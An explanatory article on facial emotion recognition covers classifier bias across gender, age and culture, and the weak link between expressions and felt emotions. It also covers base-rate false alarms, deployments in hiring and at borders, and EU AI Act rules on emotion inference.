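Judging by their formulas, texture features could be less reliable on darker skin. A shallow wrinkle usually produces a smaller difference in brightness on darker skin, while camera noise does not shrink in proportion. More of the brightness values that LBP compares are then so close that noise can reverse the result. HOG's normalisation restores the contrast but also amplifies the noise. Better exposure would reduce both effects, so their size depends on the camera and the lighting.

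Cha and Kwon compare their hybrid across datasets, features and backbones but not across groups of people, so their results do not show which groups benefit from the angles and HOG. A first check could compare recall for each gender with and without the handcrafted features on KDEF, in which 35 women and 35 men all posed the same expressions. This would reveal little about age or race, since the posers were all young and nearly all white.

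### Culture

People are somewhat better at recognising expressions posed by members of their own group. In a 2002 meta-analysis of 97 studies, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found an average advantage of about nine percentage points. Recognition was above chance across cultures, and the advantage was smaller between groups with more contact. David Matsumoto objected that many of the studies used different expressions for different groups. When posers of both groups make exactly the same muscle movements, the advantage tends to disappear. This may be because cultures differ slightly in how they pose an expression, much as speakers of one language differ in accent.

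A fair test for classifiers needs two populations and all four combinations of training and test data. If $a_{ij}$ is accuracy after training on population $i$ and testing on population $j$, the in-group advantage is

$$\tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{21})+(a_{22}-a_{12})\big]$$

Each bracket keeps the test faces fixed, so it doesn't matter if one population's photographs are easier to classify.

Matthew Dailey and colleagues, including Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba of the JAFFE project, ran a test of this kind in 2010. Japanese and American participants were each better at classifying expressions from their own culture. A neural network showed the same pattern when the researchers trained one version in a Japanese context and another in an American one. The human result is better evidence for the effect of culture, because the network's pattern could come from differences in cameras or posing instructions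 between the two sets of photographs.

Classifiers trained on CK+, which was recorded in the United States, were only 19% to 50% accurate on JAFFE. Culture may contribute to these errors, but the same difficulty applies here because the datasets also differ in many other ways. The ResNet-50 that Suresh and colleagues trained on eleven other datasets scored only 35% on GEMEP, a dataset from Geneva, so accuracy can be this low without a large cultural difference. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to record both populations with the same camera and instructions, and have annotators from both label all the faces.

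### Reducing the gaps

Balancing the training data is the obvious way to help rare and stereotyped groups, but it can mean discarding most of the images. To give five racial groups equal numbers for every expression, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues kept only 74,550 of AffectNet's 282,853 training images (26%), and they left out Indian and Southeast Asian people because there were too few of them. Balancing by gender keeps 83% of the images. Since stereotypical bias does more damage than rarity, it makes sense to start by matching the gender mix across expressions.

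Chen and Joo kept all the labels and changed the training objective instead. For each face $x_i$, they chose a face $x_j$ with the same action units and a face $x_k$ with different ones, and added the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_k)\rVert^2+\alpha\big)$$

where $f$ is the network's feature vector and $\alpha$ is a margin. The penalty pulls faces with the same muscle movements together, whatever their gender or label. The table shows the difference between women and men in the share labelled happy, in percentage points, on the CFD test images described above.

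| Training method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Features that do not reveal gender (uniform confusion) | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Gradient projection | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Separate classes for each gender and expression | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Separate output layers for each gender | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Action-unit penalty | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The action-unit penalty gave the smallest gap with both networks, although its results varied by two to three points between runs. The comparison doesn't include accuracies, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown. Without them, a small gap is hard to interpret, because a network that answered at random would also have no gap. The penalty also relies on action units detected by OpenFace, so any bias in that detection would carry over to the network.

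A small amount of labelled data from a group that the training set barely covers can greatly improve accuracy on that group. Hallmen, Kampa and André refitted only the last layer of each of their five models on a mixture of adults and children. On children who were not in the training data, accuracy rose by 21 to 27 points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 points on NIMH-ChEFS, a set of photographs of 10- to 17-year-olds. Accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. Most of the gain on CAFE came from the first 10 to 25 children. For one model, accuracy on open-mouthed faces rose from 49% to 85%.

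The researchers conclude that the networks' features already contain the information needed to recognize children's expressions, and that the errors come from how the last layer uses it. This holds within each collection, but the new layer seems to fit the particular collection more than children's faces in general. When they trained it on three sets of child photographs and tested it on a fourth, the average gain was five points at best and negative for two of the models. One model lost 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS. A school or hospital would therefore have to label faces recorded with its own cameras.

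Checking that the gap had closed would also require enough faces. If recall is around 80%, measuring the difference between two groups to within five percentage points takes about 490 faces per expression in each group, all of different people. AffectNet's validation set has 500 faces per expression across all groups.

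## From a predicted expression to a decision about a person

A classifier could have equal error rates for every group and still lead to wrong decisions, because even a correct label describes only the face. Suppose interview software labels a candidate "angry" for a fifth of the recording, and a recruiter rejects her as unsuitable for work with customers. The recruiter has assumed that her face showed what most people would call anger, that she felt angry, and that someone who feels angry in an interview will treat customers badly. A school that treats pupils labelled "neutral" as disengaged makes similar assumptions.

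Benchmark accuracy tests only the assumption about the face. Georgiou and colleagues point out that even the finer labels in the major benchmarks, such as how pleasant an emotion looks or how strongly a muscle has moved, come from annotators who judged the displayed behaviour. Testing whether the face shows what a person feels requires a separate measure of the feeling, and testing whether that feeling predicts suitability requires a record of how people later did the job, ideally including some whom the software would have rejected.

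### How closely faces follow feelings

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the common belief that people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and so on. They asked how often the expected expression appears when someone has the emotion and how often it appears when they don't. These rates correspond to a classifier's recall and false alarm rate.

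A meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. In most such studies, researchers expose people to something meant to provoke an emotion and record how their faces move. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. At that correlation, if both follow a bell curve, a person whose angry expression is stronger than average has a 60% chance of being angrier than average, compared with 50% by chance.

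The false alarm rate is largely unknown because most studies do not report it. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and they smile for social reasons. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and is commonly taken as the sign of real happiness. All eight in the smaller study were interacting with someone at the time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state, though they do not consider facial movements meaningless.

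The correlation is probably low partly because emotions are measured poorly. No bodily or brain measure reliably identifies an emotion, so researchers depend on what participants report or on assumptions about what a film should make them feel. If the measures of face and feeling each had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.30. Companies have no better measure of emotion against which to validate their software.

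### The case for a closer connection

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensities of emotion and expression was 0.30. The connection was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

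A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the average effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It also argues that the association would have been stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included studies that compare each person with themselves, and had included studies of amusement in their main analysis of happiness.

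A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, but it is far too low for judging one person, so both sides can be right about the size of the effect. The objection about comparing people with themselves matters in practice because some people move their faces much more than others. A system that had learned someone's usual range might detect a change that a general classifier would miss. Interview software that analyzes a candidate only once has no such baseline.

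The largest study by defenders of the view that facial expressions follow regular patterns examined the situations in which expressions occur, not what people felt. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network labelled expressions, and another identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. The associations between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. For example, "triumph" was associated with sport and "awe" with fireworks.

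The context network could have been influenced by the faces in the videos. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the researchers checked this by repeating the analysis on 3 million other videos with a network that used only titles and descriptions. They found the same pattern. But the expression labels came from English-speaking raters in India, who chose emotion words instead of describing movements. Alan Cowen stated a limit on the findings in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*: "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

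*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that expressions linked to 12 emotion concepts had matching meanings for observers in six countries. People in different countries can therefore agree on what a face expresses, whether or not the person feels that emotion.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, filmed participants by webcam as they watched short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and other scenes. Participants then rated their own emotions from a list of 34. This produced 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos. The researchers used the facial reactions to predict the average feelings each video had evoked in a given country.

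| Facial reactions used | Feelings predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One American viewer | American average | 0.26 |
| One Japanese viewer | Japanese average | 0.14 |
| Average of many American viewers | American average | 0.70 |
| Average of many Japanese viewers | Japanese average | 0.80 |
| Average of Japanese viewers, model trained on Americans | Japanese average | 0.01 |
| The same, after adjusting for the intensity of expressions in each country | Japanese average | 0.67 |

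Averaging helps so much because individual reactions to the same video differ widely. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in expression that was relevant to predicting the American average. If $R_1$ is this share for one viewer, the share for the average of $N$ viewers is

$$R_N=\frac{N R_1}{1+(N-1)R_1}$$

This gives 63% for ten viewers and 89% for fifty. A film studio can therefore learn a good deal about a scene from fifty viewers' faces, but a recruiter assessing one candidate can't pool results across people in this way.

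The correlation of 0.26 measures how well one person's face predicts the group's feelings, so it may understate how well it predicts that person's own feelings. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's expressions with what those same people reported feeling, 70% of the variation in feelings that expressions explained was specific to the individual. This 70% is a share of the explained variation only, and they say they cannot determine how accurately expressions predict one person's experience because they do not know how reliably people report it.

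The study also gives developers reasons for caution. A model trained on Americans did not work on Japanese viewers until the researchers adjusted for the weaker expressions in Japan, and that adjustment requires recordings from the new population. The Japanese sample had only 61 people. Anger and sadness fell on a single dimension, so the faces did not separate the two emotions that an employer might most want to distinguish. The instructions told everyone to use their faces expressively, because people in pilot tests had said they suppressed their reactions. Job candidates have more reason to suppress theirs. Cowen's first affiliation on the paper is Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expressions.

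### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Posed expressions, like those in JAFFE and KDEF, match the textbook patterns better than spontaneous ones do. Barrett and colleagues compared two studies of posing with the meta-analysis of spontaneous reactions. People asked to show how they express an emotion produced the expected movements more often, sometimes by a wide margin, than people in emotional situations did. Posed expressions may mainly show what people believe an emotion looks like.

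Even professional actors vary their expressions for the same emotion when acting out specific situations. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario.

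In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested the products on 467 posed and 470 spontaneous videos. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. The products were consistently less accurate on the spontaneous videos, and human observers did better than the software. One product, Affdex, passed HOG features to support vector machines, so at least one company was selling the kind of classifier described earlier, which relies on handcrafted features.

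Weak expressions may cause much of the difficulty. Dupré and colleagues cite a test in which an older program recognised 89% of intense expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* also reports better recognition of posed expressions and links this to their intensity.

The spontaneous videos in the eight-product test do not show how well software detects feelings, because the database's creators labeled them by judging the faces. Only 13 of the 470 clips had the label "fear" and three had "anger", so the test provides almost no evidence about spontaneous anger.

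Two studies that compared software with people's own reports had mixed results. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported the most anger in the condition designed to make them angry, but the anger measured on their faces did not differ significantly between the angry, sad and joyful conditions. Expressed joy also did not differ significantly between the joyful and angry conditions. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, about a computer tutor, reports 75.6% agreement between face software and students' reports after the researchers grouped similar emotions. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. The overall figure can be high because students report a few well-recognised emotions most of the time.

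Software can try to filter out deliberate expressions, but its reported accuracy varies between datasets. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews such methods. Spontaneous smiles tend to be smaller than posed ones, and their size and duration are more consistently related. Systems that use such cues have reached about 87% to 92% accuracy on UvA-NEMO, a dataset of 1,240 smiles. On SASE-FE, which has six expressions and equal numbers of real and acted clips, two methods reached only 67% and 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

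The Duchenne smile is a poor way to tell spontaneous smiles from posed ones, since *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* reports that it also appeared when people posed. The timing and size of a smile were more robust cues. But a spontaneous smile can be a greeting, so even a perfect detector of posed smiles would not reveal whether someone was happy.

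### When most alarms are wrong

An emotion that matters to an employer may be rare, and then false alarms outnumber correct ones even if the classifier seems accurate. Suppose employees are angry in 2% of moments, and the software detects 80% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. With $\pi$ for the share of angry moments, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

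$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.02\times0.80}{0.02\times0.80+0.98\times0.05}\approx 25\%$$

In 10,000 moments, the software detects 160 of the 200 angry ones and raises 490 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.7%, but software that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

Gaps like those measured between demographic groups make it plausible that the false alarm rate is 10% for another group. At that rate, false alarms rise to 980 and only 14% of alarms are correct. A manager who counts alarms would then misjudge individuals too. Over 500 moments, a member of this group who is never angry would trigger about 50 alarms, while a member of the first group who is angry 2% of the time would trigger about 32.

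These figures are generous because they treat the 80% and 5% as rates for felt anger, while benchmarks measure recall and false alarms against displayed anger. A more realistic calculation would have the software detect 80% of scowls and raise an alarm for 5% of faces without one. If people scowl in 22% of angry moments, the average rate from the meta-analysis, and in 3% of other moments, an invented figure, the software would raise an alarm in 21.5% of angry moments and 7.25% of other moments. Only about 6% of its alarms would then come from someone who was angry.

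A larger share of alarms is correct when the condition is more common. If it is present 30% of the time, with the original recall of 80% and false alarm rate of 5% for the condition itself, 87% of alarms are correct.

### Hiring, railway stations and borders

HireVue, an American company, sold software that scored recorded job interviews on the candidate's words, voice and facial movements. The Washington Post reported in October 2019 that more than 100 employers had used it on over a million applicants, and that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The company said the scores predicted performance at work. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, though it continued to assess speech. It said its own research had found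 that visual analysis added little once language analysis had improved.

Network Rail tested cameras with Amazon's Rekognition software at several large railway stations in Britain. According to documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and Wired reported on in June 2024, the system could estimate passengers' age, gender and emotions, and the results might help to measure satisfaction or increase advertising revenue. A contractor said that the emotion analysis had stopped during the trials. Amazon tells customers in its documentation that Rekognition assesses only the appearance of a face and that they should not treat the result as the person's internal emotional state. Passenger satisfaction is an internal state, so the proposed use went beyond what Amazon said its product could measure.

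The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a research project from 2016 to 2019 that included a lie detector for travellers. An animated border guard asked questions while software analysed small movements of the face. In an early test on 32 people, the system was about 75% accurate for both liars and truth-tellers. At that accuracy, if one traveller in a hundred lies, about 3% of the travellers it flags are liars. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it classified 4 of 16 answers as false. The European Commission has since said that the project did not include plans to deploy a working system.

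### Microsoft's withdrawal

Barrett and colleagues record that Microsoft once advertised its emotion service by claiming that the emotions it detected were "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Azure Face service, along with estimates of gender, age and several other attributes. New customers could no longer get access to these features, and existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023.

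Microsoft gave three reasons for restricting emotion recognition: scientists do not agree on a definition of emotion, inferences may not generalize across uses, regions and groups of people, and the technology raises privacy concerns. A better score on AffectNet would not have resolved any of these problems. Microsoft kept the capability for some controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A user who learns from the app that a friend is smiling gets information that sighted people already have, and can ask the friend about it.

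### What the law bans and allows

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that breach it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability of such systems. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in research on facial expressions.

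The Act covers inferences of emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not from written text. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The law separates displayed expressions from felt emotions much as FER researchers do. A developer cannot avoid the Act by labeling the output "smiling" instead of "happy" if the employer uses it to measure morale.

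The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, but they indicate how it reads the text:

- The workplace includes recruitment, so an employer may not infer applicants' emotions during interviews.
- A call centre may not use cameras or voice analysis to track its employees' anger. Tracking customers' anger falls outside the ban.
- A school may not infer pupils' attention or interest from their faces. Software that only follows eye movements during an exam, without inferring emotions, is not covered.
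- The safety exception protects life and health, and does not extend to preventing theft or fraud.
- The medical exception does not allow general monitoring of stress or burnout at work.

Emotion recognition elsewhere, for example in shops or stations, is generally legal but counts as high-risk under the Act, as do lie detectors for police and border authorities. Providers must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so the actual date depends on the Act as amended. The proposal did not change the ban or postpone the separate duty, from August 2026, to inform people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them, which has an exception for some law enforcement uses.

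Regulators could already act against emotion analysis under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for using software that inferred customers' emotions from recorded calls. In October 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned companies about emotion analysis and said it had yet to see the technology develop in a way that met data protection requirements.

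Some American states require consent instead of banning the inference. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse a video interview, explain how it works and obtain their consent. Maryland requires consent before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview. These laws do little to improve accuracy, and an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

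### Driver safety and pain

The case for driver monitoring is stronger because it often doesn't need to infer emotion. A driver whose eyes are closed cannot see the road, whatever the driver feels. EU rules have required a drowsiness and attention warning in all new cars since July 2024, and a distraction warning since July 2026. Some drowsiness systems analyse steering, while others use a camera to follow the eyelids or gaze. Under the EU's test procedure, manufacturers can compare the drowsiness warning with drivers' own ratings on a nine-point sleepiness scale. These ratings are much closer to the state of interest than an annotator's label for a photograph is. A false alarm usually just annoys the driver briefly, provided that the data stays in the car and does not reach an employer or insurer.

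Detecting an angry driver would be harder to justify. The developer would have to show that the software recognises anger in new drivers and that its warnings reduce dangerous driving, and a high score on posed faces would not be enough to show either.

Pain assessment is needed because some patients cannot describe their pain. Researchers can also control the cause of pain more directly than the cause of anger. For the BioVid dataset, researchers applied heat to 90 volunteers and recorded their faces along with signals such as skin conductance, according to Jia and colleagues. The strength of the heat is known, but people differ in how much pain it causes them. Distinguishing real from acted pain remains difficult, and one system that Jia and colleagues describe was right 72% of the time.

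PainChek, an Australian app that assesses pain in people with dementia, automatically detects nine facial movements and combines them with a carer's answers about the patient's voice, body movements, behaviour and other signs. The result therefore depends less on one photograph. In Scientific American, the psychologist Jeffrey Cohn similarly expects that software could measure the severity of depression within a clinical interview, but he does not think it could identify depressed people on the street.

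Clinical software still has to work on patients it has never seen, and the network trained on intubated patients largely failed to do this. Missing a patient's pain may also be more dangerous than a false alarm. If 30% of patients are in pain and the software performs as in the earlier example, 8% of the patients it classifies as pain-free are in pain. A nurse can reasonably examine someone sooner because of an alarm, but should not withhold pain relief because there was none.
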